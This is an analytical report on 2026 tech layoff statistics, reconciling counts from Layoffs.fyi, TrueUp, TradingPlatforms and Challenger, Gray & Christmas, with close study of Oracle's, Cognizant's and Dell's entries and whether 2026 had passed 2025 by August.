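| end of April or early May | about 92,000 | 93,038 | about 120,000 |
| late June or 2 July | 121,516 | 153,965 | nearly 160,000 |
| 6 to 10 August | 125,759 | 163,427 | 174,721 |

The first TradingPlatforms figure is from Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026). I worked out the first two TrueUp figures by subtracting the monthly numbers in CFO Brew from its mid-May total.

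TradingPlatforms added about 61,000 layoffs between early May and 2 July, roughly twice as many as Layoffs.fyi added. Cognizant was one of the additions, because Meta ranked third in May and would have ranked lower if Cognizant had already been listed with 15,000. Oracle contributed too, because Layoffs.fyi's figure for Oracle was higher than TradingPlatforms' in May but lower by September. The two companies can explain between half and two-thirds of the growth in the gap from May to August.

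The rest of the gap is harder to trace. TradingPlatforms' total grew by about 20,000 more than TrueUp's in May and June, even though TrueUp is one of its main sources. TradingPlatforms may have added older layoffs that it had missed, or included Cognizant's layoffs when TrueUp didn't.

Some of its smaller entries are at companies that a stricter compiler might leave out, such as 1,000 cuts at Ocado, a British online grocer that was reorganizing its warehouses, and 650 at Telstra, an Australian telephone company. It also lists 2,900 at Amdocs, which makes software for telephone companies. Even if Layoffs.fyi had none of these, they would explain only 4,550 of the remaining difference, so the rest must involve many more companies.

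The gap between TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi was already about 19,000 at the end of March, and most of it came from January and February. The two trackers nearly agreed for March, when TrueUp counted almost 50,000 layoffs and Layoffs.fyi counted 45,800, according to IEEE ComSoc. Both probably counted 30,000 layoffs at Oracle at the time. The gap grew by about 10,500 between late June and early August. If Layoffs.fyi lowered its Oracle figure to 21,000 in those weeks and TrueUp didn't, that change explains 9,000 of the increase.

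### Oracle's 21,000

Oracle is the largest entry on both lists, but neither list has a true count of the people it laid off in 2026.

At the end of March, Oracle emailed employees in several countries to tell them it was their last day. Outsiders could only guess how many people had received the email, and reports ranged from 10,000 to 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). The highest number became the most common one. Gonzales, for example, reported around 30,000 job cuts, including 12,000 in India.

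The trackers chose different numbers from the upper part of this range. TrueUp used 30,000, as did an early May table in LatestLY that seems to come from Layoffs.fyi. Another tracker, Skillsyncer, had 30,254, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026). TradingPlatforms had 25,254, which Oman Observer called an estimate. Both figures end in 254, so Skillsyncer and TradingPlatforms may have added the same 254 jobs from smaller cuts to different round numbers.

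Oracle published its annual report on 22 June. Its headcount had fallen by 21,000, or 13%, to about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) doesn't give a number of layoffs in its sections on the workforce and restructuring costs, but headlines such as Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026) presented the fall as 21,000 layoffs.

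The 21,000 is a net fall in staff, so it includes resignations that Oracle didn't replace and leaves out layoffs that new hires offset. Oracle was still hiring during the year. It filled only 20% of its open jobs above entry level internally, so outsiders presumably took most of the others.

The period is also wrong for a count of 2026, since it begins on 1 June 2025. Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps records of large restructurings, lists an Oracle plan from September 2025 to cut more than 3,000 jobs worldwide. The departures were due to run from 3 November to 3 January. If they went as planned and Oracle didn't refill the jobs, about 3,000 of the 21,000 belong almost entirely to 2025.

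The end date may cause a smaller error in the other direction. LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) reports that Oracle filed a WARN notice on 1 April for 158 employees in Pleasanton, California, effective 1 June, one day after the date of the headcount. If those employees stayed on the payroll until 1 June, the 141,000 still includes them, even though they had probably stopped working two months earlier. There are probably few such cases in the United States. Another website's page, also called *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), counts only 1,750 workers in Oracle's WARN notices for 2026.

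Oracle's restructuring expenses also don't show whether it laid off 21,000 or 30,000 people. It recorded $1.78 billion for the year, which is about $85,000 a person for the lower count or $59,000 for the higher one. Both amounts are plausible for a company with about two-thirds of its staff outside the United States, and the expenses include the cost of ending contracts as well as severance pay.

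Oracle expects its current restructuring plan to cost up to $2.1 billion and had recorded $1.8 billion of that by the end of May. At $85,000 a person, the remaining $300 million would pay for about 3,500 more layoffs, close to the "another 4,000 or so" that ITEdgeNews added to the 21,000 to explain TradingPlatforms' figure. But TradingPlatforms can't have reached its figure that way, because it already had 25,254 in early May, seven weeks before the filing. It probably kept its spring estimate, and the explanation came later. Double counting within the Oracle entry is therefore less likely, but the entry is still based on an estimate.

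Layoffs.fyi lowered its Oracle count, most likely in July. Its total for all companies was 121,462 just after the filing, according to TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI reducing workforce* (2026), and 121,516 on 26 June. Lee therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the Oracle count in the first few days. By 6 August the total had risen by another 4,243. If Lee subtracted 9,000 for Oracle and added Microsoft's 4,800 in that period, he must have added about 8,400 layoffs at other companies. TradingPlatforms, which already had an entry for Microsoft, added 9,462 over nearly the same weeks.

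If Oracle's entry was changed in July, it is unlikely to have caused the drop in Layoffs.fyi's total at the end of August, unless Lee lowered the entry in two steps. If all 9,000 had been removed in late August, the tracker would have had to add more than 5,000 new layoffs within about a week to reach its 2 September total. It had added only 1,421 in the previous three weeks or so. But if Oracle was still listed at 30,000 on 6 August, its entry was narrowing the gap with TradingPlatforms by 4,746.

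### Cognizant's 15,000

Cognizant could account for more of the gap than any other company, but the evidence for its layoff count is weaker than for Oracle's. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported in late July that Cognizant had cut 15,000 jobs. The same site's earlier *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) described the 15,000 as part of Project Leap, a restructuring that Cognizant expected to reduce its workforce, mostly in India. So the number is probably an announced cut or an estimate of one, and many of the affected employees may still have had their jobs in August.

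TradingPlatforms almost certainly still counted the full 15,000 on 8 August. IANS reported 16,756 layoffs in TradingPlatforms' IT services category, which would leave 1,756 for all other companies in that industry combined.

Project Leap has a budget of $230 million to $320 million, or about $15,000 to $21,000 for each of the 15,000 jobs. That is far less than Oracle's cost per job, but severance is usually cheaper in India, so a count of 15,000 jobs is possible. That count would be too high if much of the budget is for something other than severance.

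Lee may have left Cognizant out because he couldn't verify the number, since Layoffs.fyi excludes unverified reports. He is less likely to have left it out because some of the cuts are still to come, as he seems to have counted all of PayPal's two-to-three-year plan in 2026. Alternatively, he may have listed Cognizant on the site without a number, which would add nothing to the total.

### Buyouts, closed vacancies and contractors

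The two counts could also differ because they include different kinds of job losses. Judging by the large entries that can be checked, this seems to have little effect, at least for the best-known disputed cases.

Microsoft's voluntary retirement offer in April is the main example of a buyout. The company laid off 4,800 people in July, including 1,600 at its Xbox games division, according to Fortune (2026). Layoffs.fyi also lists 4,800 for Microsoft, so its total must leave out people who accepted the April offer. TradingPlatforms' figure was about 700 higher, but it dates from before the July announcement, so it was probably an early estimate rather than a count that included buyouts.

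Newspapers have counted less carefully. Investor's Business Daily reported that up to 20,000 roles were "targeted for elimination" on 23 April, in an article copied into the comments under IEEE ComSoc's piece. That day, Microsoft's offer became public and Meta announced it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people. The remaining roles, up to 12,000, must include Microsoft employees who were free to refuse the offer, vacancies that Meta had closed, or both.

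Meta closed 6,000 vacancies in addition to the 8,000 layoffs. Closing a vacancy reduces a company's planned size, but nobody loses a job. TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi both leave these vacancies out. Their figure of 10,400 for Meta consists of the 8,000 layoffs and about 2,400 from earlier in the year. Including the vacancies would raise it to 16,400.

A total can still include unfilled jobs if some of its entries match a company's fall in headcount. Layoffs.fyi's figures for Oracle and Dell may include thousands of jobs that disappeared because employees resigned and the companies didn't replace them.

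Contractors are probably missing from most counts. They work for a tech company but may be self-employed or employed by another firm. Oracle's reported headcount of 141,000 covers only full-time employees, although its filing lists payments to outside contractors among the costs of its services business. If Oracle stopped using 1,000 contractors, that headcount wouldn't change. The contractors' employer might announce layoffs, but it might not be a tech company, and it might not mention Oracle. Layoffs.fyi's published method doesn't mention contractors.

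IT workers at companies in other industries, such as those whose jobs General Motors cut in May, are easier to define, but their layoffs are harder to find. The few hundred jobs at General Motors barely affect a gap of almost 38,000, but banks, retailers and hospitals employ programmers too. To count all such layoffs, a tracker would need the occupations of the people laid off, which companies seldom publish.

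### Four dates for one cut

A cut can have a disclosure date as well as the dates of the announcement, the formal notice and the departure. This is when a financial report shows that the workforce has shrunk, often months after people have left.

Oracle's spring layoffs can be dated in four ways. The company emailed employees at the end of March, and its notice for Pleasanton is dated 1 April. Employees there were due to leave the payroll on 1 June, and the annual report came out on 22 June. Press reports also differ. LatestLY's table dates the layoffs to 31 March, while *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) dates them to 6 April. Business Standard says they were announced in June.

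All those dates fall in 2026, so the choice affects only the monthly totals. The same is true of Meta's 8,000 layoffs, which it announced on 23 April and planned to carry out on 20 May. TrueUp included them in April. Layoffs.fyi seems to have done so at first and then moved them to May. In early May, Layoffs.fyi's total for the year was about 92,000, including Meta's layoffs. By 6 June it was 116,739, of which 28,889 were in May, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026). That leaves 87,850 for January to April and the first days of June, fewer than the 92,000 counted by early May. Moving Meta's 8,000 from April to May would explain the drop.

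The choice of date has a much larger effect on Dell. Layoffs.fyi lists 11,000 Dell layoffs under March 2026, when Dell published its annual report. As FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* explains, the reduction took place over the 12 months to 31 January 2026, so everyone counted had left at least six weeks before the date on the tracker. Helhoski and VanderKnyff correctly write that Dell said on 16 March that it had reduced its staff by 10%, but LatestLY reported that Dell "eliminated 11,000 positions in mid-March".

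Eleven of those 12 months were in 2025. If Dell's workforce shrank at a steady pace, about 10,100 of the jobs disappeared in 2025 and about 900 in January 2026. The real split could be different because companies often make large cuts all at once, but the tracker's year is right only if nearly all of the 11,000 jobs disappeared in January.

Dell's number isn't a count of layoffs either, because the company didn't separate layoffs from jobs it left unfilled. Westfield's list attributes the decline to both layoffs and attrition, meaning that Dell didn't replace some people who left on their own. Dell certainly laid off some people, because it recorded $569 million in severance charges for the year, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year*.

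Dell's workforce had been shrinking since well before 2026. CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* reports that the company had 133,000 employees in its 2023 financial year, 120,000 in 2024 and 108,000 in 2025. Each of the last three annual reports showed a fall of 11,000 to 13,000. A tracker that enters these falls when Dell publishes them will show a large layoff every March, even if the company spreads its cuts over the year.

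TradingPlatforms may have left Dell out for one of these reasons, or it may have missed it. Either way, its list is closer to what happened at Dell in 2026. Moving about 10,100 of Dell's cuts to 2025 would lower Layoffs.fyi's total for 6 August to about 115,700, widen its gap with TradingPlatforms to almost 48,000, and change the comparison between 2026 and 2025.

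## What do US employer announcements and official data show?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm in Chicago, has been counting job cuts for much longer than any of the tech trackers, with yearly totals going back to 1989. Employers pay the firm to help the people they lay off find new work. Every month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them into 30 industries, one of which is Technology.

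### Technology cuts in 2026

Technology companies announced 22,291 job cuts in January 2026, three times as many as in January 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). Amazon accounted for 16,000 of them. The firm's *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) puts the total for the year through May at 123,653, up 66% from a year earlier.

The total of about 140,000 that circulated in July covers only the first half of the year. HR Dive gives the exact figure as 139,156, which is probably the source of PYMNTS's figure of close to 140,000 for American tech companies. *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) gives 149,023 through the end of July, and *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) gives 155,126 through the end of August. The latest edition, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from early December, gives 178,450 for the first eleven months.

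| Technology cuts | 2026 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 7,488 | +198% |
| January to May | 123,653 | 74,716 | +66% |
| January to June | 139,156 | 76,214 | +83% |
| January to July | 149,023 | 89,251 | +67% |
| January to August | 155,126 | 102,239 | +52% |
| January to October | 171,501 | 141,159 | +21% |
| January to November | 178,450 | 153,536 | +16% |
| Full year | – | 154,445 | – |

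Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026) gives the 2026 figure to October. *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives the full-year figure and the 2024 figure of 133,988.

The whole increase came from the first five months. From June to November 2026, tech companies announced 54,797 cuts, 30% fewer than the 78,820 in the same months of 2025. The jump to 83% in June reflects the firm's low count of about 1,500 technology cuts a year earlier.

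Some of the January cuts arguably belong to 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the high January total across all industries meant companies had made most of the layoff plans at the end of 2025. The firm dates a cut by its announcement, so it counts the January cuts towards 2026.

Announced job cuts rose in technology but fell in the rest of the economy. Across all industries, they fell by 41% in the first eleven months, mainly because 2025 included more than 300,000 government cuts. Excluding both government and technology, the January to August total still fell by 29%.

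### What counts as a technology cut

Challenger's Technology category is narrower than what the trackers count as tech, because the firm lists electronics, financial technology and telecommunications separately. For example, PayPal's May announcement of more than 4,500 cuts probably accounts for most of the 5,731 cuts that Challenger recorded in financial technology that month.

Adding those three industries to Technology gives 175,460 cuts by the end of August. The match with Hindustan Times' "over 175,000" is a coincidence, because that headline appeared on 1 September and Challenger didn't publish its August figures until 3 September.

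The wider definition also makes 2026 look less unusual. The combined total for January to August was 35% higher than in the same months of 2025, compared with 52% for Technology alone. It was still well below the 206,544 cuts for all of 2025, whereas Technology alone had just passed its full-year 2025 total. Much of the difference comes from telecommunications companies, which announced 15,139 cuts in November 2025.

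Challenger records the number of job cuts an employer announces, even if the cuts will take years. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some announced reductions are early-retirement offers, and up to August, Challenger attributed 10,419 of the year's cuts to buyouts. It doesn't name the employers, so it isn't clear whether that figure includes Microsoft's spring offer.

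An announced cut may also involve no layoff. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, points out that employers may be closing unfilled or planned positions, and that they never carry out some of the cuts. It also warns that the count leaves out jobs eliminated in small batches over a long period. The count does include some small cuts, though. In July, the firm that compiles it recorded the loss of 12 nursing jobs at a hospital in the Bronx.

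"US-based" describes the employer, not necessarily the jobs. The firm assigns a cut to the place where it happens or to the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. In January it recorded 31,415 cuts in Georgia, up from 267 a year earlier. Most of these must be the 30,000 cuts at UPS, a delivery company based in Atlanta with staff across the country.

Challenger's count of US cuts probably includes some jobs abroad. New Jersey's total rose by 12,688 in June, and Technology was the only industry to announce at least 5,000 cuts nationwide that month, so one tech company probably accounted for most of the rise. Cognizant is the most likely candidate, because it is based in New Jersey and TradingPlatforms added its restructuring, listed at 15,000 cuts, at about the same time. If so, Challenger used a lower figure than TradingPlatforms, and many of the cuts it counted as US cuts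 were in India.

Challenger probably counted fewer than 30,000 job cuts at Oracle. It recorded only 29,759 technology cuts in February and March combined, so it can't have counted 30,000 at Oracle in March, as TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi probably did. It could have included 30,000 in April's total of 33,361 only if it counted Meta's 8,000, announced on 23 April, in a later month.

Challenger's June total for all tech companies was 15,503, so it didn't add Oracle's 21,000 when the annual report came out that month either. It also doesn't seem to have corrected any earlier entry, since the monthly technology figures from June to August add up exactly to the change in the running total. A count of announcements needs correcting less than a count of people laid off, but an early overestimate can remain in it permanently.

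### Two totals that look the same

Challenger's total of 123,653 covers announcements by US-based employers from January to May. The total of 123,305 that Layoffs.fyi showed on 2 September covers tech companies worldwide over eight months. The totals differ by only 348, but because they cover different employers and periods, their similarity doesn't mean that the two counts confirm each other or that almost all the world's tech layoffs were at American companies.

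The counts differ more when compared on closer dates. Layoffs.fyi had counted 116,739 layoffs by 6 June, about 7,000 fewer than Challenger had by the end of May. By the start of September, Challenger's count was almost 32,000 higher. Challenger's count can exceed Layoffs.fyi's worldwide one, despite covering only US employers, because it includes buyouts, cuts that will take years to carry out, and perhaps announcements that Roger Lee of Layoffs.fyi never saw or couldn't verify.

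Even the people who count layoffs can mistakenly compare periods of different lengths. In its report for November 2025, Challenger compared eleven months of cuts across all industries with the full-year total for 2024 and got an increase of 54%. The increase over the first eleven months of 2024 was 62%.

### WARN notices

WARN notices record layoffs at individual sites, but only above certain sizes. Employers with at least 100 workers, not counting most part-time staff, must give 60 days' notice if they close a site or unit and at least 50 people lose their jobs, or if they lay off 500 or more people at one site. A layoff of 50 to 499 people requires notice only if it affects at least a third of the site's staff. Some states have stricter rules. New York, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

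Under the federal rules, a company with 600 people at one site can lay off 150 of them without filing a notice. A company with 50 offices can also cut 2,000 jobs without notice by laying off 40 people at each. The law combines rounds of layoffs at the same site within 90 days unless they have separate causes, but an employer can stay below the thresholds by spreading its cuts over a longer period. In late 2025 the jobs website Glassdoor called such repeated small cuts "forever layoffs", and Fortune (2025) noted that most newspaper headlines had left them out.

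The notices also leave out staff abroad, which is one reason why Oracle's notices for 2026 cover only 1,750 workers.

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, found that the notices cover only 1% to 6% of the layoffs in official US statistics. *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2024) used notices from many states and found that increases in the number of affected workers came before increases in unemployment claims and the unemployment rate. The notices are therefore more useful as an early warning that layoffs are rising than as an estimate of how many there are.

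Lists of notices may also count layoffs by the date when people will lose their jobs. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) counted more than 4,000 workers for December 2026, the largest group being 2,346 at Dreyer's, an ice cream maker. Challenger, by contrast, counted 75,321 announced cuts in November, but many of those will happen much later or never require a notice.

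### The official survey of layoffs

For its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces each month how many people they hired and how many left. It uses their answers, rather than announcements, to estimate totals for each industry. The survey counts people who quit separately from those whom the employer laid off or discharged. The second group is broader than layoffs in the usual sense because it includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended.

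The survey would count an Oracle employee in Texas when that person's job ended, even if Oracle had never announced the cut. It wouldn't count an Oracle employee in India, a vacancy Meta had closed, or a PayPal employee whose job was due to end in 2028.

Its "information" industry is a poor substitute for the tech sector. It includes software publishers and search engines, but also film studios, newspapers, broadcasters, telephone companies and libraries. Computer makers such as Dell fall mostly under manufacturing, IT services companies under professional and business services, and Amazon's warehouses under another sector.

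Official figures for the whole economy don't show a rise in layoffs comparable to the one in Challenger's technology figures. *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades at the start of December 2026. Challenger's own count for all industries was also far lower than in 2025.

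Challenger could still be right about technology. Its technology total for January to November was 24,914 higher than a year earlier, or about 2,300 a month. A monthly increase of that size would be less than half a percent of the layoffs in professional and business services in March.

Even the figures for the information industry would be a weak test. The industry has roughly 3 million employees. If employers laid off 1% of them a month, 2,300 more layoffs would be an increase of about 8%, and only some of the extra tech layoffs would be in that industry. A survey of this size can show a change that large by chance.

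The Economic Policy Institute's *Without today's jobs report, next-best data indicate a weakening labor market* describes private sources, including Challenger's count, as "clearly inferior" to federal data. That is fair for the US labor market as a whole, but the private counts, despite their faults, are more informative about a small group of companies split across official categories.

### Layoffs and the change in employment

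Layoff counts are gross figures, while the monthly change in employment is a net figure, as are the falls in headcount at Oracle and Dell. If software companies lay off 50,000 people, lose another 70,000 to resignations and hire 130,000, their employment grows by 10,000.

In October 2026, US employment grew by 165,000 and unemployment was 4.1%, although employers were laying people off throughout the month. Employment fell in November. New unemployment claims were so low that weak hiring and unreplaced departures are a more likely explanation than a wave of layoffs. The headline of Horsley and Martin's article says employers cut more jobs than they added, which could be mistaken for such a wave.

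Challenger's count of announced cuts rose by 71% in November. At least a third of the increase came from consumer products companies, which announced 16,807 cuts, probably including those in Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030. Most of the affected employees were probably still at work, so neither the employment figures nor the unemployment claims would reflect these cuts yet.

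## Had 2026 already passed 2025 by August?

By August, the 2026 count had passed 2025's on Layoffs.fyi but was still more than a quarter below it on TrueUp. The technology count kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas was below 2025's at the end of July and slightly above it at the end of August.

| Tracker | 2026 in August | All of 2025 | 2026 as a share of 2025 | Latest known 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
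| Layoffs.fyi | 125,759 (6 August) | 122,606 | 103% | 128,536 (10 September) |
| TrueUp | 174,721 (about 10 August) | 245,953 | 71% | 196,349 (23 October) |
| Challenger, technology | 155,126 (31 August) | 154,445 | 100.4% | 178,450 (30 November) |

TradingPlatforms can't answer the question from its own data, because it compares its 2026 count with TrueUp's total for 2025.

The claim that 2026 had overtaken 2025 came from Layoffs.fyi and spread in early August. Semjonova wrote on 6 August that the year's layoffs had "officially surpassed" those of 2025. Layoffs.fyi is one man's list, not an official count, but it did show 2026 ahead that day.

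The answers differ mainly because TrueUp's total for 2025 is twice that of Layoffs.fyi, so 2026 had far more to beat there.

Including or excluding a few large employers can greatly affect the comparison between 2025 and 2026. TechTarget's *Tech sector layoffs explained* lists some of the largest cuts of 2025, including more than 21,000 at Intel and 11,000 at the consulting firm Accenture. It isn't clear whether Roger Lee counted Accenture as a tech company, but its 11,000 cuts exceed 2026's largest known lead on his list, 5,930.

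Layoffs.fyi also counted fewer layoffs in 2025 than in any of the three previous years. Its totals were 165,269 for 2022, 264,320 for 2023 and 152,922 for 2024. By 10 September, the 2026 count had passed 2025's but was still about 24,400 below 2024's.

### Why 175,000 can't be compared with 122,606

On 1 September 2026, Hindustan Times put the year's tech layoffs at over 175,000. A day later, Free Press Journal gave the total for 2025 as 122,606. A reader who saw both articles could conclude that layoffs in 2026 were already 43% above the total for all of 2025.

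By TrueUp's count, tech layoffs in 2026 had not passed the 2025 total by August. The 175,000 figure almost certainly comes from TrueUp, and it is 29% below TrueUp's total for 2025. The apparent increase of 52,000 comes from comparing it with a figure from Layoffs.fyi, and most of that gap is due to differences in what the two trackers cover.

Comparing different trackers could also make it look as if layoffs had nearly halved, because Layoffs.fyi's 125,759 is only 51% of TrueUp's total for 2025.

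TechNode Global (2026) reported in February that RationalFX also had a high count for 2025, at roughly 245,000 job cuts. RationalFX has used TrueUp as a source, so its figure doesn't independently confirm TrueUp's, but it does show that a broad count for 2026 should be compared with a broad count for 2025.

### When Layoffs.fyi passed its 2025 total

On 26 June, Layoffs.fyi showed 121,516 layoffs for 2026 and 124,636 for 2025, so 2026 was 3,120 behind. By 6 August it was 3,153 ahead, so it passed 2025 during those six weeks, most likely in July.

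About two-thirds of that swing came from new layoffs in 2026, which raised that year's count by 4,243. The rest came from Lee's revisions, which lowered the count for 2025 by 2,030. Without those revisions, 2026 would still have been ahead on 6 August, but by only 1,123. It might not yet have been ahead on 2 August, when Dexter put the total at just over 124,000.

The lead then grew to 4,574 in late August and shrank to 699 on 2 September, after the unexplained fall in the 2026 total.

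The 2026 lead may even have disappeared for a day or two in between. Subtracting the 6,300 cuts that Business Standard reported for 1 to 10 September from the 10 September count leaves at most about 122,236 at the end of August, 370 below the 2025 total. This assumes that Lee added no earlier cuts to the list in those ten days and that all 6,300 were new to it. If PayPal's 220 cuts in India and another 150 or so were already on the list, there would be no shortfall. The two September readings are firmer evidence, and 2026 is ahead in both.

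On the published readings, Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its 2025 total for good by 2 September at the latest. By 10 September the lead was 5,930, so a correction would have to be one and a half times as large as the one in late August to reverse it. Further layoffs, such as the October cuts at eBay, Netflix and Electronic Arts that Gonzales mentions, have made a reversal less likely.

### The 2025 total kept changing

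Layoffs.fyi describes its page as "constantly being updated", and it updates past years too. The press has reported at least five totals for 2025. Four of them come with a number of companies, which helps put them in order because Lee tends to add companies over time.

| Layoffs in 2025 | Companies | Reported by | Lead of 123,305 over this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122,549 | 257 | Helhoski and VanderKnyff | +756 |
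| 124,201 | 271 | TechTarget | −896 |
| 124,636 | 276 | – | −1,331 |
| 122,606 | 278 | Free Press Journal | +699 |

Helhoski and VanderKnyff updated their article on 23 April, but their figure is probably several months older. TechTarget already had 14 more companies when the 2026 count stood at 35,650, well below the 92,000 in Helhoski and VanderKnyff's article. The fifth total, 123,941, could have appeared while the count was rising or falling.

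The last column shows that the lead was small on 2 September. The 2026 count of 123,305 would have been lower than three of the five totals, including 123,941.

On 2 September, the tracker showed 2026 ahead of 2025 by 699 layoffs, a lead too small to support a headline about a milestone. The 2025 total it showed that day, 122,606, is the right one to compare against, because older totals may contain mistakes that Lee has since corrected. But the totals given for 2025 differ by up to 2,087 layoffs, about three times the lead, and Lee was still making changes of that size in the summer.

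The lead of 3,153 on 6 August was larger than any known revision to the 2025 total, so the early August articles had better support than the September one.

Lee also had more time to correct the 2025 total. Eight months had passed since that year ended, while the 2026 total included layoffs from the previous week. More time for corrections doesn't necessarily make a total smaller, though. Between the first and last figures in the table, Lee added 21 companies to the 2025 list, but the number of layoffs rose by only 57.

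### What if Dell's cuts belong to 2025?

Layoffs.fyi lists 11,000 Dell layoffs under March 2026, although they cover twelve months, eleven of them in 2025. As a simple test, moving the whole entry to 2025 lowers the 2026 total by 11,000 and raises the 2025 total by the same amount, which changes the lead by 22,000.

| Treatment of Dell | 2026 | 2025 | Lead of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September, as listed | 123,305 | 122,606 | +699 |
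| 2 September, Dell left out of 2026 | 112,305 | 122,606 | −10,301 |
| 2 September, Dell moved to 2025 | 112,305 | 133,606 | −21,301 |
| 10 September, as listed | 128,536 | 122,606 | +5,930 |
| 10 September, Dell moved to 2025 | 117,536 | 133,606 | −16,070 |

Moving Dell's 11,000 or leaving it out reverses the answer on every date. It should arguably be left out, because it is a fall in headcount that includes people who resigned.

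Moving the entire Dell entry to 2025 is an extreme case, since some of the jobs disappeared in January 2026, but moving much less would change the result. On 2 September, moving 350 jobs would have put 2025 ahead. On 10 September, it would have taken just under 3,000, or about 27% of the entry. If Dell shrank at a steady pace, about 92% of the entry belongs to 2025.

Oracle's entry has the same problem as Dell's. Its 21,000 probably includes about 3,000 people who left under a plan from September 2025. Moving only those 3,000 to 2025 would turn 2026's lead of 5,930 on 10 September into a deficit of 70. If Lee had already listed them under 2025, removing them from 2026 would leave 2026 ahead by 2,930.

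These tests put 2026 lower relative to 2025 than a full correction would. Dell may have cut more jobs since February 2026, but those cuts won't appear until its next annual report. The 2025 total may also include Dell's previous headcount drop of 12,000, most of which happened in 2024. Some cuts that employers announced late in 2025 took effect in 2026. A full correction would require checking the date of every entry in both years, and nobody has published one.

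Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its 2025 total by August, but only under the tracker's own way of dating layoffs. Its data can't show whether more tech workers lost their jobs in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### The same months of both years

Comparing eight months of 2026 with all of 2025 is a poor way to find out whether layoffs have increased. The date when 2026's total passes 2025's full-year total depends on layoffs in late 2025 as well as those in 2026. Comparing the same months of each year on the same tracker avoids this problem.

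Before later revisions, Layoffs.fyi counted 70,474 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, 136% more than the 29,845 it counted in the same quarter of 2025. The 2026 figure is uncertain, since another reading from the end of March was 81,747, but the known corrections are too small to erase the increase. Subtracting all 11,000 layoffs at Dell and the 9,000 by which Lee seems to have lowered Oracle's count still leaves 50,474, or 69% more than a year earlier.

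Layoffs.fyi's exact count for January to August 2025 isn't available, but according to Semjonova, the 2025 count didn't pass 100,000 until late October. At the end of August 2025 it must have been below 100,000, perhaps much lower, because Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in October. The count at the end of August 2026 was about 122,000, at least 22% higher than a year earlier.

This comparison is less sensitive to how Dell's 11,000 job cuts are dated. Spreading them evenly over the twelve months would reduce the 2026 figure to about 112,000 and raise the 2025 figure to at most 106,400, so the first eight months of 2026 would still be ahead.

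The 2026 count also reached 100,000 in May, about five months earlier in the year than the 2025 count did. I trust this comparison more than the date on which 2026 passed 2025's full-year total, because no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

By the end of June, Challenger had counted 62,942 more tech layoffs in 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but the difference had shrunk to 24,914 by the end of November.

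Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) reported more than 52,000 technology job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, the most for a first quarter since 2023.

At the end of July, 2026 was 5,422 cuts short of the full-year total for 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers announced another 6,103 in August, the lowest monthly total of the year to that point, putting 2026 ahead by 681.

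The lead of 681, about as small as Layoffs.fyi's 699, grew over the following months. Trading Economics lists 10,799 technology cuts for September, which raised the lead over 2025's full-year total to 11,480. By the end of November, the lead was 24,005.

Challenger's count therefore passed its 2025 total for good in August, just as tech layoffs were slowing. From September to November 2026, tech companies announced 23,324 cuts, 55% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Passing the 2025 total in August mostly reflects the large layoffs between January and May, and it is weak evidence about the months that follow. But when the Layoffs.fyi count passed its 2025 total early, Free Press Journal took it as a sign that the industry's "broader workforce correction is far from over".

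TrueUp hasn't published the monthly figures for 2025 needed for the same test. The next best comparison is between its daily average for 2026 to date and its 2025 average of 674 a day. In March 2026, IBTimes UK reported a pace of 704 a day, about 4% faster than in 2025. By early August the pace was 787, or 17% faster. By 23 October it had fallen to 663, slightly slower than in 2025.

TrueUp may still have counted more layoffs by 23 October 2026 than by the same date in 2025. On Challenger's count, a third of the technology cuts in 2025 came in the last four months of the year. If the layoffs TrueUp counted followed a similar pattern, its count by that date in 2025 was below what the full-year average implies.

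However, TrueUp's 2026 count had still not passed its full-year 2025 total by 23 October, when it was at 80% of that total and 49,604 people short. To close the gap by 31 December, the count would have to rise by about 719 people a day, compared with about 292 a day since early August.

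## What did the year-end projections say, and how did they fare?

The lowest year-end figure in the press was a count that a reporter mistook for a forecast. On 14 September 2026, CNews' *ИТ-компании избавляются от сотрудников* ("IT companies are getting rid of staff") predicted in its headline that almost 130,000 people would lose their jobs in 2026. The Russian site's text gives 128,500 by the end of the year and credits Business Standard, which was quoting Layoffs.fyi. But Business Standard's figure, 128,536, was the number of people tech companies had already laid off by 10 September.

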